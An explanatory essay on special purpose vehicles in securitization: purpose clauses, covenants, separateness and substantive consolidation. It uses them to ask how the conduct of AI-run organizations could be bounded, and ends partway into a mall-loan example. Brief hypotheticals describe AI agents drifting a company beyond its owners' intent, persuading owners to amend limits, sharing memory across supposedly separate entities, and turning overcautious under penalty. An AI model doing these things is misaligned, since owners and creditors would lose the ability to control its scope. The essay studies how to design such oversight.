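# Special purpose vehicles as a template for bounding AI-run organizations

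## What a special purpose vehicle is and why lenders want one

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a legal entity that may do only one narrow thing, such as hold a pool of car loans or own a single office building. Its charter sets out the activity, its contracts rule out almost everything else, and its lenders could lose money if it doesn't comply. Many lawyers and rating agencies call it a "special purpose entity" (SPE). SPVs are routine in finance. In July 2026, for example, a Toyota trust of this kind issued six classes of notes in a $1.9 billion deal, according to BCR Publishing's *Toyota completes US$1.9bn auto receivables securitisation* (2026).

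Lenders developed the limits that hold a special purpose vehicle to one activity because they wanted a pool of assets that would keep paying them after the firm that assembled it had failed. How far those limits can also hold a company run by AI depends partly on this original purpose.

### A pool of car loans

Suppose a car lender has $100 million of outstanding loans and wants cash now to make new ones. It sets up an entity, usually a trust, and transfers the loans to it. The entity sells $90 million of notes to investors and passes that money to the lender. In exchange for the other $10 million of loans, the lender gets ownership of the entity, which entitles it to whatever remains after the noteholders are paid. Bankers call this securitization.

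The car lender is the *sponsor* and the new entity is the *vehicle*. Since the vehicle has no staff, it hires a *servicer* to collect instalments, chase late payers and repossess cars. The servicer is typically the sponsor or an affiliate, according to Chambers' *Securitisation 2024* (2024), a guide for practising lawyers. A *trustee* holds the loans as collateral for the *investors* and pays out the cash under written rules. Trustees typically avoid discretionary acts unless the investors direct them, according to the same guide. The sponsor usually hires and pays a *rating agency*, which grades the notes by how likely the investors are to be paid in full and on time.

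Now follow one month's cash. Suppose the car loans charge 12% a year, the notes pay 5% and the servicer earns 2% of the pool. In the first month the borrowers pay $1 million of interest and $1.5 million of principal, while loans worth $300,000 go bad. The trustee then divides the $2.5 million in a fixed order:

| Payment, in order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Trustee's fee | $8,000 |
| Servicer's fee | $167,000 |
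| Interest to noteholders | $375,000 |
| Principal to noteholders, matching what borrowers repaid | $1,500,000 |
| Extra principal to noteholders, covering the bad loans | $300,000 |
| Sponsor, as owner of the remainder | $150,000 |

The vehicle ends the month with $98.2 million of loans against $88.2 million of notes, so the $10 million cushion is intact. In a worse month, the sponsor's $150,000 disappears first, then the cushion shrinks. Noteholders lose money only once the cushion is gone, and they then have no *recourse*, meaning no right to collect the shortfall from the sponsor.

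Actual deals have more parts but the same basic structure. In September 2025 Santander Consumer USA, a subprime car lender, offered investors notes under the prospectus for *Drive Auto Receivables Trust 2025-2* (2025). The trust was to hold $1.87 billion of loans, with an average interest rate of 19.76%, to back $1.60 billion of notes paying between 4.14% and 4.90%. Santander Bank services the loans. Wilmington Trust is the trustee for the owners, and Citibank is the trustee for the noteholders. Payments follow a fourteen-step order that starts with the trustees' fees and ends with the holders of the ownership certificates.

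### What happens when the car lender fails

Suppose first that the car lender borrows $90 million without a vehicle, pledging its $100 million of loans as security. If it files for bankruptcy, a rule called the automatic stay stops the investors from seizing the collateral. The American Bar Association's *Bankruptcy Remoteness*, a 2022 white paper by a committee of finance lawyers, describes what can happen next. The court may let the car lender spend the borrowers' instalments on its own running costs, provided it gives the investors some other protection, such as a claim on other property. The court may even let a new lender take a claim on the loans that ranks ahead of theirs. The investors may be repaid eventually, but they have lost control of the timing and perhaps of some of the money.

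The vehicle now owns the loans, so the car lender's creditors can go after the lender's ownership interest in the vehicle, the $10 million cushion, but not the loans. The instalments keep coming in and the trustee keeps paying the notes. Investors can therefore judge the borrowers and worry less about the lender, and they accept a lower interest rate as a result. Gorton and Souleles (2007) argue in *Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization* that avoiding the cost of bankruptcy is a large part of why such vehicles exist.

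All of this depends on a *true sale*, a transfer that a court will treat as a sale rather than a loan secured by the assets. Courts look at the substance of the deal, and the most important factor, according to the American Bar Association committee, is recourse. If the car lender has promised to cover every loan that defaults, it has kept the risk a buyer would normally take on, and the "sale" looks like borrowing. A promise to compensate the vehicle for loans that did not match their description on the day of the sale generally does not threaten true sale treatment.

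The seller's right to any surplus also points towards a loan rather than a sale, and the car lender in the example has kept that right. Sponsors deal with this by using two vehicles. Santander Consumer sells its loans to a subsidiary that is itself an SPV, and the subsidiary sells them on to the trust and initially holds the ownership certificates. The lawyers want at least one transfer in the chain to pass as a true sale.

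There is little case law on whether transfers in a securitization are true sales, given the size of the market. As of 2022, the committee could find no published decision that settled the question. In six cases with similar facts outside securitization, two courts upheld the sale and four found a loan. The closest thing to a test came in the bankruptcy of the steelmaker LTV, which had sold inventory and receivables to two vehicles. In 2001, an Ohio judge declined to change an order that treated those assets as LTV's own property. The parties then settled and agreed that the transfers were true sales, so no court made a final ruling. Santander Consumer USA warns buyers of its notes that a court might decide the loans still belong to the sponsor.

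A true sale keeps the seller's other creditors away from the loans, but it doesn't protect investors from a bad pool, false records or a servicer that stops working. Tricolor, another subprime car lender, filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025 amid fraud allegations, and federal prosecutors were investigating whether it had pledged the same collateral twice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vervent Set to Take Over Servicing Tricolor’s Auto Loans* (2025). Nine days later, the bankruptcy court authorized a replacement servicer and let it pay for the handover from the collection accounts. By mid-October, the rating agency KBRA (2025) had downgraded all 34 of its outstanding ratings on seven Tricolor securitizations. Some holders of the junior notes say the notes fell from full value to less than 10% of it, according to the credit-news service Octus.

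### Buildings and power plants

A car-loan trust is about as passive as a legal entity can be. Two other common types have more to do.

One example of a special purpose vehicle is a company that owns a single commercial building and borrows against it. A developer with twenty buildings puts each in its own company, so that trouble at one building does not affect the lender on another. According to *Bankruptcy Remote Entities in Commercial Real Estate Transactions* (Facciolo and Knight, 2015), lenders often insist on this for loans above some threshold, typically $10 million to $20 million. The company may own nothing but the building and owe nothing beyond the loan and a limited amount of ordinary trade bills, but somebody still has to find tenants, set rents and fix the roof.

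The other is the project company, which builds and runs one large installation, such as a power plant or a mine. The *Definition of Corporate Exposures* in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook describes the usual borrower as an SPE that may only develop, own and operate the installation. The lender relies almost entirely on income from the installation's output. The *Project finance discussion paper* from AFME, a trade body for European financial markets, lists the covenants that go with such loans. They restrict the company's activities, further borrowing, dividends and capital spending. Cash passes through specific accounts in a set order, and the company pays operating and supply costs before debt. Running a power plant requires many decisions about fuel, maintenance and staffing, so the project company is probably a better model for AI-run organizations than the car-loan trust, although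 the trust shows the mechanism more clearly.

A special purpose entity (SPE) is *bankruptcy remote* if it is designed so that it is unlikely to enter bankruptcy or be drawn into its owner's. Facciolo and Knight note that "Not all SPEs are BREs" (bankruptcy-remote entities). A company formed to hold one building is an SPE, but to make it bankruptcy remote, its owner must add provisions, notably a requirement that an independent director, someone without ties to the owner, consent to any voluntary bankruptcy filing. Usage varies, though, and the American Bar Association committee reserves "SPE" for entities that already have these features.

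Lenders settle for a vehicle that is "bankruptcy-remote" because they cannot make one "bankruptcy-proof". *Securitisation 2025* (Bjerke, Reis and Kopel, 2025) explains that courts will not enforce an outright ban on a voluntary filing, so designers have to use indirect methods. One method is to limit the vehicle's activities. A company with a single business, no employees and no unrelated property takes on few unrelated debts, so it has few creditors who might force it into bankruptcy. Because lenders restrict a vehicle's activities largely to limit its creditors, a record of notes paid on time is only indirect evidence that a narrow purpose controls how an organization behaves.

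### "Robot firms"

Gorton and Souleles describe SPVs of the car-loan kind as "essentially robot firms" and list their typical features. The vehicle has little capital of its own, no independent management or employees, and no physical location. A trustee handles its administration, receiving and distributing cash under rules fixed in advance, and makes no other decisions. A servicer looks after the assets under contract. The designers structure the vehicle so that, in practice, it cannot go bankrupt. In *Shining a Light on Special Purpose Entities in Ireland*, written for the Central Bank of Ireland, Golden and Hughes (2018) likewise found that the directors of such entities typically have little or no discretion.

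Investors already put billions of dollars into companies with no employees, relying on documents, outside checkers and fixed cash flows rather than a manager's character. If that works for these companies, perhaps it could also work for one managed by AI.

Courts have also had to decide whether an entity with no employees can be held responsible for what others do in its name. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a group of student-loan trusts that had no employees over the way their contractors serviced the loans. The trusts argued that the bureau had no authority over them, but a federal appeals court ruled in March 2024 that it did. Although the bureau dropped the case in April 2025, Santander Consumer USA still warns its investors that regulators may rely on the ruling against other trusts.

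But "robot" can mean a machine that repeats a fixed motion or one that works out for itself what to do next. Gorton and Souleles mean the first kind, and they call the vehicle an "automaton" because it has no substantive decisions to make. Anyone who puts AI in charge of a company presumably wants the AI to make many decisions.

*A Transactional Genealogy of Scandal* (Bratton and Levitin, 2013) describes the SPE less favorably, as a "corporate alter ego" of its creator, and traces one deal structure that uses it through the affairs of Michael Milken, Enron and Goldman Sachs. Enron alone created more than 3,000 off-balance-sheet vehicles. This description is compatible with the earlier one, since an entity that makes no decisions of its own cannot refuse a bad instruction from the firm that built it. After the financial crisis, bank supervisors took a milder view, and the Basel Committee's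 *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009) stressed that using such entities is not inherently a problem. On either view, confining a vehicle to one activity does not determine whose interests that activity serves.

### AI-run organizations and drift

An *AI-run organization* is one in which AI agents, rather than people, make the daily decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge, whom to pay, and which contracts to sign. People may still own it and may have set its goals. There are already proposals to give such companies their own legal form, including a 2026 Delaware draft bill. *Drift* occurs when an organization's conduct moves away from what the people entitled to direct it have set. A long run of individually sensible decisions can cause it without any malice or malfunction, and companies with human managers drift too.

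Suppose AI agents run a company that sells garden furniture. They notice that instalment plans bring in more profit than the furniture itself, so they expand the credit business. Later they buy consumer loans from other firms, and within two years the company is a lender with a small sideline in furniture. The owners may feel that the company has drifted, but the agents haven't breached its charter, because an ordinary modern charter allows any lawful business and every step was lawful. To check for drift, a creditor, an auditor or a judge would have to reconstruct what the owners originally had in mind, and the owners may disagree about that or never have written it down.

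The Drive trust, by contrast, may engage in only ten kinds of activity, nearly all of them steps in acquiring the car loans, holding them, and issuing and paying the notes. If it started buying boat loans from an unrelated seller, anyone with the list and the trust's bank statements could see the breach without asking what Santander had intended. But the last item on the list allows any action "necessary, suitable or convenient" to the rest, which leaves some room for argument. The list also makes it much easier to detect a change in what the trust does than a change in how it does it. For example, a servicer that began to harass borrowers over late instalments would still be collecting car loans, so checking its activities against the list would not reveal the change.

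## The purpose clause: confining an entity to one activity

A purpose clause is the provision in an entity's charter that states what the entity may do. An ordinary company's clause typically allows "any lawful act or activity". The clause for a special purpose vehicle instead lists a few permitted activities and prohibits all others.

### A clause, phrase by phrase

Facciolo and Knight give typical wording for a company that owns a single building. Its main phrases work as follows:

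| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "own, maintain, operate, lease, etc. the real property" | Names one asset and what the company may do with it |
| "engage in any lawful act or activity" | Matches an ordinary company's clause, but the next phrases narrow it |
| "related or incidental to" | Requires some connection with owning the building |
| "necessary, convenient or advisable for" | Requires that the act also help, though it need not be essential |
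| "including entering into the loan documents" | Confirms that the company may sign its own mortgage loan |

The clause confines the company mainly by naming one property. The company could not run an identical building next door, even if it ran the first one well. The verbs also limit what the company can do. In a finished charter, the drafter replaces "etc." with a full list, and if that list omits "develop", an owner who wants to add a new wing has to rely on the looser words at the end of the clause.

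Lawyers include that looser tail because nobody can list in advance everything a building's owner will have to do. The company must open a bank account, replace a boiler, appeal a tax bill and perhaps settle with a visitor who slipped in the lobby. Without the tail, each of these could be a technical breach.

The drawback of this wording is that it is vague. "Necessary" alone would be a demanding standard, but the clause also allows acts that are only "convenient" or "advisable." The company's own managers are the first to judge what is advisable, and a capable manager, human or AI, can usually find a reason why something profitable is also good for the building.

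Purpose clauses for other assets are structured similarly. The Drive trust's list of ten activities also has a tail, as described above. According to Bycraft's *Single-Purpose Entities and Independent Directors*, a typical equipment finance vehicle may acquire, lease, finance, refinance and eventually liquidate the equipment, usually railcars or aircraft. The list covers the equipment from purchase to disposal, after which the vehicle has nothing left to do.

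### The limits around the clause

Lenders supplement the purpose clause with specific prohibitions, called negative covenants. Most of these are easier to check than the clause itself, because they concern things recorded in accounts and registers.

The first restriction is on debt. The company with one building may owe only its loan and ordinary trade bills, and it generally may not give anyone but its lender a claim on its property. *Special Purpose Entities* (2021), by the law firm Cadwalader, would allow the trade bills only if the borrower is an operating business. This limit keeps other creditors away. It also makes it hard for the company to expand, because managers who want to enter a new business must pay for it out of rent or persuade the owner to put in more money.

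The charter also specifies which property the company may own, including furniture and equipment. This limit rules out much of what the tail might otherwise allow. Suppose a hotel company's managers want to buy the car park across the street because it would be "convenient" for guests. The purpose clause could plausibly be read to allow this, but the company may not buy the car park because it is not on the list of permitted property.

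Limits on employees work less directly. Staff can bring claims over pay, injuries or dismissal. A hotel still needs cleaners and cooks, but the owner can hire a management company that employs them. In a conventional company, a limit on staff also restricts how much work the company can do for itself. Such a limit would restrict an AI-run company much less, because the company could add more AI agents, which are not employees.

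A ban on mergers stops the owner from getting around the other limits by combining companies. If the hotel company merged with a chain of nightclubs, the resulting company would have the nightclubs' debts, leases and lawsuits as well as the hotel. Similar reasoning applies to a reorganization, a dissolution or a sale of the vehicle's main assets.

These limits would do little if the owner could freely rewrite the charter. According to Facciolo and Knight, lenders generally forbid changes to the relevant provisions without their consent until the borrower has repaid the loan in full. If the lender has securitized the loan, the owner also needs a rating agency to confirm that it will not downgrade, withdraw or qualify its ratings because of the change. The lender may also be a third-party beneficiary of the charter, so it can enforce the provisions without being a member of the company. In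 Europe, some vehicles have an independent shareholder with a "golden share", and the other shareholders cannot amend the charter without that shareholder's vote.

This lock on amendments may be the most transferable part of the design. Even an excellent purpose clause would do little to confine an AI-run company if its AI agents could persuade a passive owner to amend the clause whenever it got in the way.

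### What S&P looks for

Rating agencies have written down what they expect of such vehicles. S&P Global Ratings' *Structured Finance* (2017) lists seven features that bear on whether a vehicle is likely to stay out of insolvency:

- restrictions on its objects and powers
- limits on debt
- independent directors
- restrictions on mergers and reorganizations
- limits on amending its charter
- separateness from its owner
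- a security interest over its assets for the benefit of noteholders

A company's "objects" are the businesses it may pursue, and its "powers" are the legal means it may use, such as borrowing or giving a guarantee. S&P considers whether the charter or the deal documents confine the vehicle to activities "needed to carry out the transaction". This is stricter than "convenient or advisable", the test in the clause for a single building. S&P cares about this limit for the same reason the lenders do. If a vehicle proposes to enter another business, S&P considers how that business would affect the vehicle's cash and its ability to pay the notes, rather than automatically rejecting the proposal.

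S&P is similarly flexible about debt. A vehicle may be able to take on more debt without losing its standing if the new debt ranks below the existing notes, carries the same rating, or belongs to a separate series with its own pool of assets. S&P also looks at whether creditors have agreed not to start insolvency proceedings and to seek payment only from the assets that back the notes.

Because separate series are allowed, one vehicle can keep issuing notes against new pools of loans. S&P asks the vehicle to notify it before each new series, even an unrated one, so that it can reconsider the existing ratings. A narrow purpose therefore restricts the kind of business a vehicle does, but not necessarily the amount. Preventing an AI-run company from becoming too large or too influential would require a separate limit on size.

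No single feature decides whether S&P Global Ratings considers a vehicle insolvency-remote. The agency calls insolvency remoteness "a matter of opinion and not a fact", and presents its criteria as a guide to its analysis rather than a set of rules. A vehicle could have all the right clauses and still receive a poor assessment, or lack a clause and make up for it in another way.

The 2017 criteria apply worldwide except to US deals, for which S&P kept separate and mostly older documents. They are no longer the latest version. S&P Global Ratings' *Kommunalkredit Austria AG (Public Sector Covered Bonds)* (2026), a rating report on an Austrian bank's bonds, cites a methodology of the same name dated May 29, 2025.

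S&P has also had separate criteria for vehicles in the Cayman Islands since 2002. According to Mondaq's *Structured Finance Criteria Introduced for Cayman Islands Special Purpose Entities*, they mostly match the general criteria but differ on where the restrictions on activities should appear. Placement has mattered because courts once treated a limit in a company's charter very differently from the same limit in a contract.

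### When acts outside the charter were void

Under the traditional doctrine of *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"), a company had no legal capacity to act outside its stated purposes, and any contract it signed for some other business was void. The doctrine strongly restrained companies from drifting into other activities, but it often harmed people who were not at fault.

An English case from 1953, *Re Jon Beauforte (London) Ltd*, shows the problem. The company's charter allowed it to make and sell clothes, but it had moved into making veneered panels. When it failed, it owed money to the builder of its factory, its veneer supplier and its fuel supplier. The court held that none of them could claim in the liquidation, because the panel business was outside the charter. The fuel supplier lost even though a clothes maker needs fuel too, because the company had ordered the fuel on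 letterhead that described it as a panel maker, and the law presumed that anyone dealing with a company knew the contents of its public charter.

Suppliers bore the losses from a drift that the company's managers had caused. Careful trading partners had to read the charter before every significant deal and guess how a court would interpret it. Companies reduced the problem by writing charters that listed every business they could imagine, so the purpose clause restricted very little. That process ended with the "any lawful act" clause.

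Legislatures also cut the doctrine back. Under section 124 of Delaware's corporation law, an act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. Lack of power can still matter in three kinds of lawsuit: a stockholder may ask a court to stop the act, the corporation may sue the directors or officers responsible for the loss, and the state's attorney general may sue to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the corporation. If the act is part of a contract, a court can block performance at a stockholder's request only if every party to the contract is before it and the result would be fair. The court may also compensate the other side for its losses, but not for expected profits.

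Creditors are not on that list, so a bank that lends to a Delaware corporation cannot use section 124 to stop the corporation from straying outside its charter. Cadwalader advises lenders to put their restrictions in the borrower's charter so that any violation "would be ultra vires (void)" under local law, but that claim is too strong for a Delaware corporation. Facciolo and Knight note, however, that owners of commercial buildings rarely use corporations and mostly choose Delaware limited liability companies. Section 124 does not govern those companies, and the effect of a breach depends more on their own agreements.

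### Why a breach still matters

Lenders compensate for the charter's weakness by repeating its limits in the loan agreement. Breaching a limit is then an event of default, which typically entitles the lender to demand immediate repayment and to take the building if the company cannot pay.

The owner may also become personally liable. Loans to single-building companies usually give the lender no recourse to the owner, but the owner often signs a guarantee that applies if the company does certain prohibited things, commonly including breaching the special-purpose covenants.

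Suppose an investor buys a hotel for $50 million, using $15 million of their own and a $35 million nonrecourse loan. If the hotel fails, the investor loses at most $15 million. But if the hotel company has breached a covenant, and the breach makes the loan fully recourse, a sale of the hotel for $25 million would let the lender pursue the investor for the missing $10 million too. A forbidden side business that earned $200,000 a year would hardly be worth that risk.

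This arrangement avoids the main injustice of *ultra vires*. If the hotel company starts a forbidden business, its suppliers can still enforce their contracts against it, and the lender's penalties fall on the company and its owner. The suppliers do not have to study the charter, while the lender, which does, has a large sum at stake.

The penalty can also be too severe. Borrowers worry that a trivial slip could turn a nonrecourse loan into a personal debt, and Facciolo and Knight advise borrowers' lawyers to negotiate the wording. An AI manager facing such a penalty might reasonably become very cautious and ask for consent to things no lender cares about. That might be tolerable for a warehouse but burdensome for a company that has to make hundreds of unusual decisions a day.

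The more serious weakness is that a lender enforces the clause for its own benefit. It can waive a breach that makes the loan safer, and it has no reason to object to conduct that harms customers or neighbors but leaves the cash flow intact. Its interest also ends when the loan is repaid, after which the owner can usually amend the charter and start any lawful business. An AI-run company funded entirely by shareholders would have no such lender, so somebody else would need both the right and a reason to object.

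A new purpose clause also doesn't cover what a company did before adopting it. Cadwalader warns lenders about "recycled" vehicles, which may still have debts or lawsuits from business they did before the current deal. The firm suggests that the lender require the company to state that it has met the special-purpose requirements since its formation, and the company is in default if that statement is false.

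### A hotel's restaurant, roof and spare cash

Suppose a company owns one hotel under the clause set out above, with the usual covenants. It could almost certainly run the hotel's restaurant, because the clause allows it to "operate" the property and guests expect to be able to eat there. But the company would then owe money to food suppliers and staff, and could face claims from diners who occasionally fall ill. It could avoid most of these liabilities by leasing the space to a separate restaurant business.

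But suppose the company keeps the restaurant, and the kitchen starts delivering meals across the city. After two years, deliveries bring in more than the rooms. The managers could argue that the extra income helps repay the loan, so the deliveries are "advisable" for owning the building. The lender could reply that the company's main business is now catering. Both readings are reasonable, and the clause does not settle which is right. The furniture company drifted from its original business in much the same way, although its charter was far broader.

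Antennas are an easier case. The company may "lease" the property, which includes the roof, so it can rent space there to a phone company. This brings in rent and creates few new liabilities. If the hotel company bought its own antennas and sold phone service, it would need equipment and customer contracts that have little to do with a hotel. The limit on assets would probably prevent that, even if the managers could persuade someone that it was convenient. Whether the antennas are allowed therefore depends on whose business they belong to.

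A loose purpose clause might allow the vehicle to lend spare cash to its parent company. The loan involves no new line of business, and the parent could argue that its own survival is good for the hotel. Lenders are therefore likely to forbid such loans in a separate covenant. S&P Global Ratings' list of separateness covenants, which keep the vehicle distinct from its owner, includes a promise not to lend to any other entity except as the deal documents allow.

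The same documents that ban loans to the parent may let the company pay it any surplus as a dividend once the company has met its obligations. A loan would leave the hotel company with an asset that is worth something only if the parent can repay, so the hotel's lender would again be exposed to the parent's finances. A dividend leaves no such asset, and the company's accounts show that the money has gone.

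Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, describes a common breakdown in which cash goes directly to the parent, even though the agreements require it to move through the vehicle. Such transfers work as unsecured financing and can hide the parent's shortage of cash. Sometimes lenders accept a similar arrangement from the start. At General Growth Properties, a shopping-center owner that filed for bankruptcy in 2009, cash left the vehicles' accounts every day to pay for the parent's operations. According to Bycraft, the lenders knew this, and the bankruptcy court would not let them disregard it later.

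### Narrow, precise and enforced

Narrow, precise and enforced purposes are different things, though they are easily confused. A purpose is narrow if it rules out most activities, and precise if two strangers, given the same facts, would agree on whether the company had complied. It is enforced if somebody can discover a breach, has the power to respond and would gain by doing so.

A charter that only lets a company preserve the character of one historic house is narrow, but two honest architects could disagree about whether a glass extension complies. A fund that may buy any share listed on the New York Stock Exchange has a broad purpose, but anyone can check its purchases against the list. A company that may only own a particular warehouse has a purpose that is both narrow and precise, but if the company has no debt, a sole owner can change that purpose whenever they like.

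The car-loan trust has all three properties, so its record cannot show which matters most, and copying only the most visible one is risky. A law requiring every AI-run company to adopt a narrow purpose clause might achieve little if the clause ended with a broad catch-all and nobody outside the company had a reason to read it.

Suppose the furniture company's charter had allowed it only to buy and sell garden furniture and to do anything incidental to that. Offering instalment plans to its own customers would probably count as incidental, since many furniture shops do it, but buying consumer loans from other firms would not. The company would therefore have breached its charter, but only after credit had become the more profitable part of the business. If a covenant had capped customer credit at, say, 10% of annual sales, the breach would have come earlier, and an auditor could have checked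 for it without deciding what a furniture company is for. But somebody would have had to choose the 10% and guess, before the company opened, that credit might become a problem.

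## Separateness covenants: keeping the vehicle apart from its owner

A company can keep to its one permitted business and still be hard to tell apart from its owner. A hotel company might only run its hotel but let its parent collect the room charges, pay the laundry bill and sign the contracts. If the parent then fails, its creditors will argue that the two were really one business and that the hotel should help pay the parent's debts. Lenders guard against that argument with *separateness covenants*, promises that the vehicle will behave as an entity distinct from its owner. According to Facciolo and Knight, a vehicle makes these promises in both its charter and the loan documents.

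### The standard promises

The American Bar Association committee gives a typical list of seventeen promises, taken from S&P's criteria. Some overlap, and they come down to thirteen:

| Promise | What would show a breach | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its own bank account and not mix its funds with anyone else's | Borrowers' instalments sitting in the sponsor's account | Bank statement |
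| Pay its own debts from its own money | The sponsor's account paying the vehicle's auditor | Bank statement |
| Lend nothing to others, except as the deal allows | A transfer to the parent with a promise to repay | Bank statement and deal documents |
| Buy none of its owners' shares or debt | A purchase of the parent's bonds | Bank statement |
| Guarantee no one else's debts and pledge nothing for them | A signed guarantee of the parent's loan | Contracts and public filings |
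| Keep its own books and financial statements | No ledger apart from the parent's | Accounting records |
| Use its own name, stationery, invoices and checks | A supply contract in the parent's name | Contracts and letters |
| Follow the formalities in its charter | A major decision without the required written consent | Minutes |
| Deal with affiliates at arm's length | A fee well above what an unrelated firm would charge | Judgment |
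| Bear a fair share of shared office costs | Half the rent charged to a vehicle that uses one desk | Judgment |
| Pay its own staff and have enough of them | The parent's employees doing the vehicle's work unpaid | Payroll records, then judgment |
| Present itself as separate and correct known misunderstandings | An unanswered letter from a supplier who thinks the parent is the customer | Letters, then judgment |
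| Keep adequate capital for its business | A cushion too thin for losses the managers could foresee | Judgment |

The promises about cash are the easiest to check. If the car lender moves a month's $2.5 million of collections into its own account and leaves it there, anyone with the statement and the payment schedule can see the breach. But the statement doesn't always show why money moved, so a checker may need other documents to tell whether a payment from the vehicle to its parent was a permitted dividend, a forbidden loan or a fee for real work.

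The promises that need judgment depend on a comparison that may not be available. The servicer in the car-loan example earns 2% of the pool a year. An auditor can ask other servicers what they would charge, and if they quote between 1.5% and 2.5%, the fee is probably fine. A brand license that only the parent can grant would be much harder to price. Deciding how much capital is adequate is harder still, since it depends on how bad a year the vehicle should be ready for.

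AI management would make some of these promises harder to apply. If the same AI agents ran both the parent and the vehicle, they would be on both sides of every contract between the two. Even if the prices were fair, there would be no real bargaining to show it, which is already a problem for companies whose officers work for both sides. The list also doesn't cover shared software or customer data, so two companies could keep separate bank accounts while their agents worked from the same memory. The vehicle must have enough employees only "in light of its contemplated business operations". A car-loan trust meets that standard with no employees, and an AI-run company might claim to do so too.

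The American Bar Association committee warns that a vehicle must follow the covenants, not just have them in its charter, to benefit from them in court.

### What happens if a court pools the assets

The danger is *substantive consolidation*, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of legally separate entities. The US Bankruptcy Code does not mention this remedy, so courts rely on section 105(a), which lets them issue any order "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Code.

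Suppose the car lender fails with $110 million of debts and $50 million of assets, not counting its stake in the vehicle. The vehicle has $100 million of loans and owes $90 million on its notes. If the court keeps the two apart, the noteholders get their $90 million and the remaining $10 million goes to the lender's creditors. If the court pools everything, there is $150 million to cover $200 million of claims, or 75 cents on the dollar:

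| Creditors | Kept separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Noteholders, owed $90 million | $90.0 million | $67.5 million |
| Car lender's creditors, owed $110 million | $60.0 million | $82.5 million |

Pooling moves $22.5 million from the vehicle's lenders to its sponsor's lenders without increasing the total. The shift can be larger in practice. In a case that a Delaware bankruptcy court decided in 2017, creditors of a grocery chain's holding company argued that consolidation would cut their recovery from 100% to 21% and raise the recovery of the operating companies' creditors from nothing to 20%.

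These figures treat the notes as unsecured. In a real car-loan deal, the trustee holds the loans as collateral, and Facciolo and Knight point out that a court would still respect a secured creditor's claim to its collateral after consolidation. The noteholders might therefore get their $90 million eventually, but the automatic stay would delay them, and the court could extend the term of the debt or lower the monthly payments.

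### Three tests, and a car lender that mixes the cash

Courts usually begin with how closely the entities resemble a single business. The American Bar Association committee lists seven factors that they weigh:

- consolidated financial statements
- common ownership and interests
- guarantees between the companies
- difficulty in telling their assets and debts apart
- transfers made without the proper formalities
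- mixing of assets and business functions
- savings from running everything at one site

When a sponsor wholly owns a vehicle, covenants can do little about common ownership, and accounting rules may require the sponsor to include the vehicle in its group accounts. The covenants mostly address the other factors.

If the entities look like one business, courts next consider how consolidation would affect their creditors, but federal appeals courts disagree about how to do this. The D.C. Circuit adopted a balancing test in *Auto-Train* (1987). The party seeking consolidation must show that the entities are substantially the same and that pooling them would avoid some harm or bring some benefit. If a creditor objects that it relied on the separate credit of one entity, the court may consolidate only if the benefits "heavily" outweigh the harm. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits also use a balancing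 test.

The Second Circuit was stricter in *Augie/Restivo* (1988). It allowed consolidation only where creditors had dealt with the companies as a single economic unit and had not relied on their separate identities, or where the companies' affairs were so entangled that consolidation would benefit all creditors.

The Third Circuit took a similar approach in *In re Owens Corning* (Ambro, 2005). Banks had made a $2 billion unsecured loan to Owens Corning and some of its subsidiaries, with guarantees from other subsidiaries. The guarantees gave the banks claims on companies that the group's other creditors could not reach. A district court consolidated the group, which would have made the guarantees worthless, and the Third Circuit reversed. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the opinion described the consolidation plan as "a ploy to deprive one group of creditors of their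 rights".

Under *Owens Corning*, someone who wants consolidation over a creditor's objection must prove one of two things. The first is that the companies ignored their separateness so badly before the bankruptcy that creditors relied on the breakdown and treated them as one company. The second is that their assets and debts are so mixed together after the filing that separating them would be prohibitively expensive and hurt every creditor.

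Suppose the car lender sweeps one month's $2.5 million into its general account, spends some of it and files for bankruptcy. Under *Auto-Train*, the lender's creditors could point to the common ownership and the mixed cash, and they would gain $22.5 million from pooling. The noteholders would reply that they bought notes payable only from the vehicle's loans. The noteholders should win on the arithmetic, because the creditors' gain would equal the noteholders' loss and so couldn't heavily outweigh it. But the American Bar Association committee observes that courts using this test tend to declare that the benefits outweigh the harm without doing any arithmetic, so the noteholders could still lose.

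The noteholders would have a much stronger case under *Augie/Restivo*. They relied on the vehicle's separate identity, and the servicer's records list every instalment by borrower, so accountants can work out how much of the mixed cash came from the vehicle's loans. *Owens Corning* would probably lead to the same result. Even if the accountants charged $3 million, that would be far less than the $22.5 million unsecured noteholders would lose through pooling, so keeping the entities apart would not hurt every creditor.

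Two years of such sweeps could change the answer, particularly if the lender had also lost track of which loans it had sold. If sorting out the records would use up most of the money, even the noteholders might be better off in a common pool.

The noteholders can lose money if the vehicle's cash is mixed with its owner's, even if the two are never consolidated. If the trustee can't trace the missing instalments, the vehicle may become an unsecured creditor for that money, and unsecured creditors in this example recover a little over half of what they are owed.

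Courts disagree about whether they can consolidate a bankrupt company with one that has not filed for bankruptcy, such as a healthy vehicle. The committee notes that the Supreme Court has recently been cutting back bankruptcy judges' equitable powers, which may make consolidation less likely. But it also cites the law professor Douglas Baird's observation that judges who think consolidation is needed for a quick reorganization tend to find it possible under whatever test applies.

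### The lawyers' opinion

Before the notes are sold, the sponsor's lawyers usually give investors a *non-consolidation opinion*. In this letter, they describe the sponsor and the vehicle, compare them with the companies in past cases, and conclude that a bankruptcy court should not consolidate the two. The opinion is a reasoned prediction and does not bind any court.

The lawyers typically assume that the vehicle has followed its separateness covenants and will continue to. They rely on certificates from the sponsor's managers for many of the facts and do not audit the bank accounts. They also assume that somebody will argue the case properly and that the law will not change after the date of the letter.

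In the car-loan example, the first of these assumptions fails on the day the lender sweeps the cash. The letter's conclusion then no longer applies to the vehicle the investors lent to, though nobody has to withdraw the letter and the investors may not learn that anything has changed. The American Bar Association committee suggests that the letter may still be evidence that they relied on the vehicle's separateness. Such reliance matters under all three tests.

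### Cherryland Mall

Separateness covenants can also hurt people who have kept the vehicle's money and paperwork in order. In 2002 the company that owned Cherryland Mall, near Traverse City, Michigan, borrowed $8.7 million against it. The loan was nonrecourse, with exceptions, and David Schostak, a developer, guaranteed the debt if any of them applied. Wells Fargo later held the loan as trustee for a pool of securitized mortgages.

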